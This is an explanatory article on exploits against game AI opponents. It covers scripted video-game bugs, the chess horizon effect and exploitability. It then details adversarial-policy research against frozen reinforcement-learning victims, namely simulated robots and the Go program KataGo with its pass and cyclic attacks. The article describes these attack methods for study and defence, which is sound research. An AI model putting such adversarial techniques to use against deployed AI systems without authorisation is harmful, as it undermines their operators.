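# The "AI Breaker": exploiting the blind spots of game AI opponents, from video games to superhuman Go programs

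## What is an "AI Breaker", and why do game opponents have blind spots?

An AI Breaker is a player's action or sequence of actions that reliably exploits a flaw in a game's computer opponent. The name comes from TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue recurring devices in fiction and games, which defines it as bad AI that "allows game-breaking exploits". The longer account here comes from *AI Breaker*, an article on Tropedia, a copy of TV Tropes with its own editors.

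Tropedia gives several reasons why such tricks exist. The programmers may not have anticipated the trick, or they may have found no effective counter to it. A bug may make the program behave in unintended ways. Even a program with no mistakes can be exploited if it always gives the best possible reply, because it can become so predictable that the player plans around it.

The article then lists well over a hundred examples, nearly all of them players' unsourced recollections. These are decent evidence that a trick worked for somebody, but weaker evidence about why it worked, since most of these players were guessing at code they had never read.

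Every computer opponent has a policy, a rule for choosing its action in each situation. Programmers can write the policy by hand, as they do for most video games. They can have the program search ahead through possible moves and score the positions it reaches, as classic chess programs do. Or they can train a neural network through self-play, in which the network improves by playing against copies of itself. All three methods leave blind spots, though in different places.

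Designers include some weaknesses on purpose. A University of Michigan lecture on game design advises students to make enemies stop moving before they attack, pause to ready their weapons, and react slowly to attacks from behind. TV Tropes notes that players often prefer an opponent they can learn to outmanoeuvre, in moderation, to one that plays perfectly. An AI Breaker goes further, because the trick keeps working and the contest disappears. Developers can easily allow one by accident, because the intelligence they manage to put into a game is "fairly constrained and painfully brittle", as Steve Rabin writes in *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a chapter of a handbook for game programmers.

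### Opponents that follow hand-written rules

A hand-written policy is a set of conditions and responses. According to TV Tropes, it usually goes wrong when nobody has written a rule against some poor move, because the program can then rank that move above its other options.

The simplest failure is a case the programmers left out. In *Age of Empires II*, a strategy game about building and besieging towns, the computer's soldiers had instructions to attack walls but none to attack gates, so a town wall made entirely of gates was nearly indestructible. The first *Age of Empires* had a similar gap. When two priests tried to convert the same enemy unit at once, the unit had no way to choose which priest to attack and stood still until it changed sides.

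Other tricks work because the program misclassifies a threat. In the fighting game *Dragon Ball Z: Burst Limit*, the computer sidesteps beam attacks, which works against narrow beams. One character's "Final Flash" apparently counts as a beam, but it spreads out in a cone, so the opponent sidesteps straight into it. Blocking would have greatly reduced the damage. According to Tropedia, the trick works better on higher difficulty settings, because the program ranks dodging above blocking and a harder opponent dodges more often.

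TV Tropes gives an example from the *Yu-Gi-Oh!* card games in which the computer's cheating causes its mistake. Programmers often let a computer opponent read information directly from the game engine, since simulating what a human player can perceive is much harder. In several of these games, the computer can therefore identify the player's face-down cards. One such card, Fusilier Dragon, is a high-level monster that normally requires sacrificing two other monsters, but a player may lay it down without a sacrifice if its attack and defence are halved. The program takes the high level into account but not the halving, so it doesn't attack until it has stronger monsters of its own. A human opponent could not make this mistake because they would not know what the card was.

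A predictable reply can be enough even where no single response looks foolish. Players of *Mortal Kombat 3* call one such trick the "hypnotic walk". The player stands about a jump's length from the opponent and steps backwards and forwards in turn. The computer copies the pattern and does nothing else for as long as the player keeps it up. A player who has landed one hit can then walk back and forth until time runs out, and win on remaining health. (Landing that one hit on the hardest opponents is the difficult part.)

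In an old Nintendo baseball game, repeating one pitch produced a perfect game of 81 consecutive strikes. A slow pitch made the computer's batter move to the front of the batter's box. A slow curve could then miss the front of the plate, so the batter did not swing, but still cross the back of it, so the umpire called a strike.

The best-documented case comes from the first generation of *Pokémon* games, *Red*, *Blue* and *Yellow*, where several independent accounts agree on the mechanism. Players send creatures to fight one another in turns. Each creature knows up to four moves, and every move has a type, such as Psychic or Normal, which is strong against some types of target and weak against others. According to Glitch City's *Super effective move AI flaw*, an article on a wiki about faults in these games, computer-controlled trainers put moves of a strong type first even when the move does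 no damage. Here is how the rule plays out for Dragonite, the last creature of the trainer Lance, with the moves that Reboil's *Dragonite* lists:

1. The player sends out a creature of the Poison type.
2. The program compares the types of Dragonite's four moves with the target. Slam and Hyper Beam are Normal moves that do damage. Agility and Barrier are Psychic moves that only change Dragonite's own condition; Agility, for instance, raises its speed.
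3. Psychic is strong against Poison, so Agility and Barrier go to the front of the queue. No step in the rule asks whether a move hurts anybody.
4. On the next turn the target and the four moves are the same, so the program makes the same kind of choice again.
5. The player's creature attacks, unopposed, until Dragonite faints.

Moves in these games have a limited number of uses, which should eventually break the loop, but the computer's trainers do not use theirs up. TV Tropes points out that this cheat makes the trap permanent. In February 2014, thousands of people played a shared game of *Pokémon Red* by typing commands into a chat, which made the play erratic. They reached Lance's level 62 Dragonite with little left except a level 36 Venomoth, which is part Poison, and the Venomoth won. TV Tropes reports that a level 3 Weedle can also beat it.

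Glitch City reports that the developers changed the rule in the sequels, *Gold* and *Silver*, so that an opponent no longer locks itself onto a harmless move in this way. TV Tropes says that the old logic largely survived and only the unlimited uses of moves were removed, but its evidence is a somewhat different trick. A player with a level 5 team beat opponents above level 70 by swapping between creatures immune to whichever attack was coming, until the opponents ran out of moves. The two accounts could both be right, since they describe different tricks. Fixing the first flaw did not make opponents any harder to predict. Similarly, a patch for *Soul Calibur 4* stopped players from luring the final boss into jumping off his own tower, but they went back to throwing him, which does full damage however high his defence is.

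### Search and the horizon effect

A searching program works out the consequences of its moves, so it does not need a rule for every case. It generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. Each move by one side is a ply. The program has to stop at some depth, where an evaluation function scores each position. In chess, the score reflects factors such as each side's remaining pieces, king safety and pawn structure. The program then works backwards through this tree of moves, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

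The depth limit is unavoidable. If every position offers 30 legal moves, there are 30<sup>10</sup> possible sequences of ten plies, about 590 trillion, and each further ply multiplies that by 30. Skipping hopeless branches greatly reduces the number, but it still grows with every ply.

Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, named the resulting weakness the horizon effect in 1973. A program that searches ten plies, or five moves for each side, does not reach the payoff of a plan that takes 12 to 20 plies. It does nothing to stop that plan unless its evaluation function happens to penalize the early stages.

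The horizon can also cause blunders. Suppose a program searches six plies and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth, but that giving away a rook delays the loss until the eighth. Within six plies, that line loses only a rook, so the program gives up the rook and then loses the queen anyway. Programmers reduce the problem with quiescence search, which searches further along lines where captures or checks are pending. This helps when a queen is about to be captured, but much less when an opponent builds pressure slowly with no captures or checks pending.

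Strong chess players built a style around this. They played quietly, kept pieces on the board so that there were many possibilities, and collected small advantages that would matter only much later. Short traps were pointless because the search would find them. Mueller (2002), annotating the first game of a match between world champion Vladimir Kramnik and the program Deep Fritz, expected Kramnik to aim for closed positions, which are hard for a computer to handle.

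In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a six-game match against IBM's Deep Blue. He chose unusual openings to take the machine out of its opening book, a stored library of good first moves, because he expected it to play the start of a game badly if it had to calculate for itself. The tactic backfired, and he lost the match 3½–2½. He wrote afterwards that the passive approach had not been his own style either, so he had handicapped both players.

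Kramnik's eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002 went better at first. He won the second and third games with what ChessBase, the company behind Fritz, later described as conservative play for a long-term advantage that the computer did not understand. He then lost the fifth game through a severe blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, the kind of sharp fight in which computers excel. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* reports that Kramnik was unwilling to risk more sharp battles, and that the last two games were short draws, leaving the final score at 4–4.

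Unlike Kasparov, Kramnik also had a copy of his opponent to practise against for months, because Deep Fritz's programmers had frozen its code before the match. An opponent that stays fixed while the challenger studies it is much easier to exploit. When he played a newer version in 2006, he again steered most of the games into slow positional play but lost 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). He lost one of his two defeats by overlooking a checkmate in one move, so the score is a poor test of the strategy.

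Anti-computer chess therefore fits the definition of an AI Breaker only loosely. Kramnik exploited a real flaw twice in a row, but doing so never became a method that anyone could follow. According to Tropedia, which includes chess among its examples, beating the best programs took grandmaster skill as well as the special tactics, and even a draw was impressive.

### Learned policies, and how to measure a weakness

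A network that learns through self-play stores its policy in millions of numerical weights, not in a list of rules where a player could find a gap. Training adjusts the weights so that choices that led to wins become more likely. Go programs of this kind usually add a search on top of the network. Its training games are between copies of the same system, so if no copy ever steers the game into a certain kind of position, the network gets no practice with such positions and may play them very poorly.

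Players also don't have to find the gap by hand. A forum user posting as DIAMBRA_AIArena described a learning program that had found a sequence of moves to trick a game's scripted opponent and run out the clock, much as the hypnotic walk does.

Game theorists use exploitability to measure weaknesses of every kind in any type of policy. It is how much more than the game's fair value the best possible counter-strategy can win against that policy. Exploitability is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. If a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the fair value is 0 because the game is symmetrical.

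Now suppose a bot plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock earns 0, and always playing scissors earns −0.25. Mixing the three only averages these results, so no strategy earns more than always playing paper, and the bot's exploitability is 0.25.

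The same calculation works for any bot. If it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then constant paper earns *r* − *s*, constant scissors earns *p* − *r*, and constant rock earns *s* − *p*. These three numbers add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and the bot is exploitable. They are all zero only when the bot plays each option a third of the time.

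This clarifies Tropedia's remark about opponents that are too predictable. Predictability is itself a weakness in rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose at once, and fighting games come close to that because they involve split-second guesses. In chess and Go, players take turns and nothing is hidden, so a perfect player could announce every reply in advance without losing anything. A predictable chess program is vulnerable only if some of its predictable moves are bad.

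Exploitability also differs from strength in the everyday sense. The rock-heavy bot breaks even against someone who picks at random, and it beats a constant scissors player by 0.25 points a game. In a league full of scissors players it would have an excellent record, but its exploitability would still be 0.25, and nobody would notice the weakness until the bot faced a paper player.

The paper player is not a master of the game either, since constant scissors beats constant paper every time. Constant paper beats the rock-heavy bot, and the bot beats constant scissors. Results like these, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are called non-transitive. When they occur, beating a strong player doesn't prove that the winner is strong, which is how a strategy that loses to amateurs could defeat the Go program KataGo.

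Non-transitivity can also mislead a system that learns through self-play. Suppose a learner always plays rock, then trains until it beats a copy of its current self. It now always plays paper. Another round of training leads it to always play scissors, and a third returns it to rock. Each new version beats the one before it, but all of them have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

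## Can a program learn to find such exploits by itself?

Finding the best counter to a rock-paper-scissors bot takes three short calculations. Most games are far too complicated for that, but a program can search for a good counter by trial and error. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots solely to beat one particular opponent, and some of the robots learned to win by falling over. Later researchers adopted both the method and the term "adversarial policy". An adversarial policy beats a particular victim through legal actions that make the victim blunder, without being good at the game in general.

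### Attacking from inside the game

Researchers already knew how to make game-playing networks fail by tampering with their input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues altered the screen images that networks received while playing *Pong* and three other Atari games. They calculated which way to change each pixel to steer the network away from its preferred action. Changes too small to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image often cut the score by half or more. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song found calculated changes about ten times as effective as random noise.

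These attacks require access to the victim's sensors. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave pointed out that anyone with that much control over a robot has easier ways to break it.

The Berkeley group therefore chose a different threat model, or set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Their attacker controls only the other player, so it must move that player's body to change what the victim observes. The simulator's physics still applies, so limbs can't pass through each other or bend beyond their joints' limits. The attacker can play against the victim any number of times but can't inspect the victim's network weights.

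The victim's policy also stays fixed throughout. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model after testing it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Kramnik had the same advantage when he practised against a frozen copy of Deep Fritz.

### How freezing the victim simplifies the problem

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on both players. Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*) stand for the probabilities of the possible next states when the current state is *s*, the adversary does *a* and the victim does *v*. If the victim is still learning, the way it chooses *v* keeps changing. A frozen victim always draws *v* from the same probabilities, π(*v* | *s*), whenever the game is in state *s*. Averaging over that draw gives a new set of probabilities that depends only on the state and the adversary's own action:

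*T*<sub>adv</sub>(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> π(*v* | *s*) *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*)

(For robots, whose actions vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.) This is now a single-player problem. The victim has become part of the environment, like the floor or gravity, and the adversary needs the policy that maximizes its expected total reward:

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

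Here *R* is the reward at timestep *t*, and γ, which was 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The formula includes no separate reward for confusing the victim or for playing well.

The attacker can't calculate the answer because π is unknown, so it has to learn from experience. It can do this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and shifts towards those that led to reward.

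The rock-heavy bot is a simple example. Against the frozen bot, each of the three moves has a different average score. After enough games, the learner settles on paper without having seen the bot's policy. But if the bot then switches to scissors, the learner loses every game. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) uses a similar example to show how much the attack depends on the victim staying the same.

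### Four games between simulated robots

The victims came from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, a project done mostly at OpenAI. Gleave and colleagues used four of its games:

- *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
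- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoid robots wrestle in a ring, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other falls.
- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In the first two games the roles differ, so two separate networks trained against each other. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as long as the victims, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each of 11 victims, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random starting points and tested the best one over 1,000 games.

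In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It dropped to the ground, never stood up, and twisted its limbs into odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in *Kick and Defend* also stayed on the ground. Gleave's 2023 lecture slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, report that it won 93% of games, compared with 80% for a normal goalkeeper. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes the kicker doing "a weird little sideways dance" before it falls over.

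Other groups reproduced the effect in *You Shall Not Pass*, with varying success. The adversary in a separate implementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, won 71% of games, also by falling down and moving seemingly at random. When Bui and colleagues ran the original method, its adversary won 56%, compared with 38% for the normal blocker.

A change in the rules may have helped. In the original game, a blocker that stopped the runner got its full reward only if it was still standing at the end. Gleave and colleagues dropped this condition. The runner had trained against a blocker rewarded for staying on its feet, so it probably got little practice against one lying on the ground. Its losses still count as failures, because both versions penalized the runner for not crossing the line.

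### Why does lying on the ground work?

Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim to rule out the possibility that the adversary was somehow getting in the runner's way without touching it. The masked victim had the same network as the normal one, but instead of the adversary's real position, it always received a fixed value typical of the start of a game. If the adversary were winning by obstruction, hiding its position from the runner should not have helped the runner.

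| Blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary's wins depend on the runner observing its position. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse for having extra information, because it could always ignore it. Masking is not a general fix, because the masked runner does much worse against a blocker that tries to stop it. The results are also non-transitive. The normal blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker.

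Masking doesn't show whether the adversary's particular movements matter, since the runner might fall over in front of any opponent it had not met in training. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. They won 30% to 50% in *Kick and Defend*, where the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, but the adversary still did far better. Most victims therefore needed more than an unfamiliar opponent to make them fail, and the adversary had learned particular movements that did so.

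The adversary also barely relies on seeing its victim. Bui and colleagues hid the victim's position from the blockers in *You Shall Not Pass*. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but the win rate of an adversary trained with the original method fell only from 56% to 48%. The adversary was mostly following a fixed routine, much like a player doing the hypnotic walk in *Mortal Kombat 3*.

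Nobody has fully explained what goes wrong inside the victim. Gleave and colleagues measured how unusual the activity in the victims' networks was compared with games against a normal opponent. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent came close, even though the random opponent hardly ever won outside *Kick and Defend*. Unusual activity therefore can't be the whole explanation. Gleave's best guess, in the interview with Filan, is that victims learn to rely on cues that work against normal opponents. For example, a kicker might step one way when the goalkeeper's limbs point the other way. An adversary that exaggerates the cue enough could make the kicker overadjust and lose its balance.

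Self-play could have found this weakness, since it also trains opponents to beat the victim. Gleave told Filan that his group tried starting the attack from a normal opponent that was already fairly good at beating the victim, but further training did not improve it, because small changes to normal play did not help. An attacker trained from a random start learned a completely different strategy and won easily. Bansal and colleagues had rewarded their robots for basic skills such as standing and walking during roughly the first 10–15% of training, which probably steered them away from strategies that involve lying down. Gleave had expected the random start to fail, because an untrained robot almost never beats a competent one, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying.

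### Where the attack was weaker

In *Sumo Humans*, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not use the same trick. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and the first victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the second and third victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. In *Sumo Ants*, the attack mostly failed. In Bui and colleagues' version of the experiment, the adversary won 10% of games, compared with 39% for a normal opponent.

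Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers it observes. It takes 24 numbers to describe the positions of a humanoid's joints and 15 to describe an ant's. More numbers allow many more combinations, so self-play covers a smaller share of them.

The comparison between humanoids and ants is weak evidence for this. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are also more stable, with four legs and a low centre of mass, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. Bui and colleagues add that an ant can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent.

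Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a better test with *Simple Push*, a game in which two players move around a flat surface. At first the attack failed. It succeeded after they let each player send the other one of 50 symbols at every step, even though the symbols had no effect on movement or scoring and a perfect player would have ignored them. With fewer than 25 symbols, it failed. Since nothing else about the game had changed, this supports the hypothesis much more directly. However, the adversaries trained for up to twice as long as their victims. Czempin and Gleave also beat some victims in *Laser Tag*, a simple game on a grid, so players of small games can be vulnerable too.

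### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to let the victim practise against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner from *You Shall Not Pass*, meaning that they continued its training, for another 20 million timesteps. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (They give the starting figure as 86% in some places and 87% in others.)

A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against each of them in about half its games, did better, but the normal blocker still beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%.

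Retraining had removed the first exploit, but when Gleave and colleagues froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack, new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. According to Gleave's slides, one of them won 88% of games against its retrained victim and 76% against the original runner, which it had never trained against.

The new adversaries played differently, physically stopping the runner by lying flat on the ground and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues took this to suggest that retraining protects against attacks that work purely by confusing the victim, and that more rounds of it might help further. Bui and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They built a stronger attack, in which the adversary also receives predictions of the victim's next move. A runner retrained against the original kind of adversary won only 46% of games against the stronger one, compared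 with 33% for a runner without the retraining.

### Were the victims just bad at the game?

These victims were among the best of their kind in 2020, but they were not very skilled. Gleave told Filan that the kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". Perhaps they fell over because they had never properly learned to balance, in which case a more capable system would not have the same problem. One bad step may be enough to make a two-legged robot lose, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that in such robot games an adversary can often win by causing only small changes in what the victim does.

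Results from video games are open to the same objection. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) used several methods to train agents to play *Street Fighter II*, froze the best agents, and trained a new opponent against each. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of their games on average. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks, a tactic that would fit into Tropedia's list. But the game's own scripted opponents could beat most of the agents too, so beating the agents is not strong evidence of a hidden flaw in an otherwise good player.

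Settling the question required testing the attack against a strong opponent. Gleave predicted in the interview that the attack would still work against a top-level neural network playing without search. He expected it to be much harder against a program such as AlphaGo, which also searches ahead, because the attacker would have to fool the program even after it had examined the consequences of a bad move.

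## How did a strategy that loses to amateurs beat the strongest Go program?

Gleave later tested that prediction with Wang and colleagues by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They found that search made the attack harder, as he had expected, but did not stop it. Their adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players. Yet a team member who was a novice at Go beat the same adversary by dozens of points.

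### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, and losing a large group usually means losing the game.

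A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. Human players rarely capture dead stones and instead agree to remove them at the end of the game.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then counts their stones and the empty points those stones surround. White gets a bonus, 6.5 points in these experiments, because Black moves first.

### How KataGo chooses a move

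KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines search with a neural network that has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Without search, KataGo picks its move from the policy head alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays like a weak professional.

With search, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations and adds about one position to it per visit. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't there yet. The value head scores the new position, and that score goes into the average for every move on the path. On its own turns, KataGo follows the move *c* with the highest value of

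*V*(*c*) + α π(*c*) √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*))

Here *x* is the position before the move, and *V*(*c*) is the average score of the positions examined so far after *c*. π(*c*) is the policy head's probability for *c*, *S* is the number of positions in the tree from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, KataGo subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest result.

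The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has barely explored. Suppose α is 1 and *S*(*x*) is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 79 positions, which gives 0.60 + 5/80 = 0.66. Move B has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.3 and 19 positions, which gives 0.55 + 3/20 = 0.70. The next visit goes to B, even though A has the higher average. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move with the most positions below it.

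Self-play trains the policy head to imitate the search's choices and the value head to predict who won. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits a move, though they inferred this indirectly by chaining together results between several programs.

The search still depends on the value head. If the value head misjudges a certain kind of position, more visits mostly add more wrong scores to the average, until the search gets deep enough to reach the loss itself.

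### Training the adversary

As in the earlier work on robots, Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen victim. The adversary was a much smaller network of the same type as KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It started from random weights and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

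The researchers had to change the search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Against KataGo, this method would have predicted the adversary's own moves instead of KataGo's. So on KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary ran the position through KataGo's network and sampled a reply from the policy head. It could then look ahead for lines in which KataGo in particular would blunder.

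This attack requires more access than the robot attack did, because the attacker must be able to query KataGo's network on any position, though it never reads the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has this access.

The predictions are close to perfect when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate its strength when it searches. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search every time it simulated a KataGo turn. That multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the main experiments used the less accurate version.

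A random network would also lose practically every game against full-strength KataGo and so would have very little to learn from, so the team used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's old networks are all public, so the adversary could start against an early one and move up whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network without search, the team raised KataGo's visits in steps, from 2 up to 131,072.

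### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network without search. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

The adversary secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then placed a few stray stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary had the higher score.

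The computer scoring rules credit an empty region to a player if it touches only that player's stones. The empty points in the adversary's corner touched only the adversary's stones, so they counted for the adversary. The rest of the empty board touched both KataGo's stones and the adversary's stray stones, so it counted for neither player. The scoring program left the stray stones on the board because it removes only stones that would die whatever the two players did, and these could have survived if KataGo had never answered them.

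In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last stone, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but passing would make it lose by about 86.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these computer rules at least as often as on any others. Its network also receives the rules being used as part of its input, and Wang's team had switched off the optional settings that make it pass in a more human way.

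That seems a fair answer, but the pass attack is still a minor weakness because a little search removes it. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 it could not win. KataGo without search is also vulnerable to much cruder tricks. A hand-written program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White.

The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The pass attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

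The patch introduced a new flaw. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses their stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo had to play. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

When the team repeated the original training against the patched KataGo, the adversary found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, and then captures the ring. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move:

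- The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead. Elsewhere, the adversary stays near the edges and leaves KataGo the centre.
- From move 74, it slowly surrounds the black stones that surround its dead group. Over the next hundred moves or so, those black stones link up into a ring, with white stones both inside and outside.
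- Until move 189, KataGo can save the ring with a simple move that somebody who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere.
- At move 189, the adversary cuts off the last escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way back.

In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more gradually. KataGo's network badly overestimates the safety of these rings, which are very rare in ordinary play.

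The adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's settings | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The samples in the last two rows are small. With 50 games, a 72% win rate is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, which is still above half. On a good home computer, KataGo takes over an hour per move to search 10 million visits, which is too slow for a routine defence.

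More search helps KataGo, but the adversary partly adapted to it. The team's Go expert looked for KataGo's last chance to save each lost game. In 25 losses at the lower level of search, that chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the fastest possible capture. In 25 losses at 10 million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves before. This resembles the horizon effect in chess, because a program that looks further ahead still loses to traps that take longer to close. The team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

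Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and about a hundred times as much as the pass attack. An earlier version used 7.6% and won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. Most of the compute went to running KataGo's search during the training games. The adversary played about 1 million games, compared with nearly 57 million for KataGo.

That much training could have produced a good Go player, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call the result an attack if their adversary had been stronger than KataGo. But the novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because it was predicting KataGo's replies instead of a human's, but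 the team doubts that better predictions would have made much difference.

The results are therefore non-transitive: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a beginner would have no chance. The adversary was also still planning around predictions of KataGo's moves, and its new opponents repeatedly played different ones.

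Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, did far better when he studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, which was then the strongest bot on its server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits a move.

Pelrine then played the bot JBXKata005 in handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave it three extra stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

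He sets up a small group and lets the program surround it, then surrounds the program's ring and makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The cyclic attack is the closest match in the research to an AI Breaker because players can teach it to one another and win with it repeatedly, much like the hypnotic walk in *Mortal Kombat 3*. By contrast, no player could copy the adversarial robots' joint movements, and Kramnik's approach to Deep Fritz required a world champion. The cyclic attack still requires some skill at Go, and it took a machine to find it. Players and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

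### Shin Jin-seo and Ke Jie

Only one of two similar-sounding stories from 2026 is about an exploit. In July, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it.

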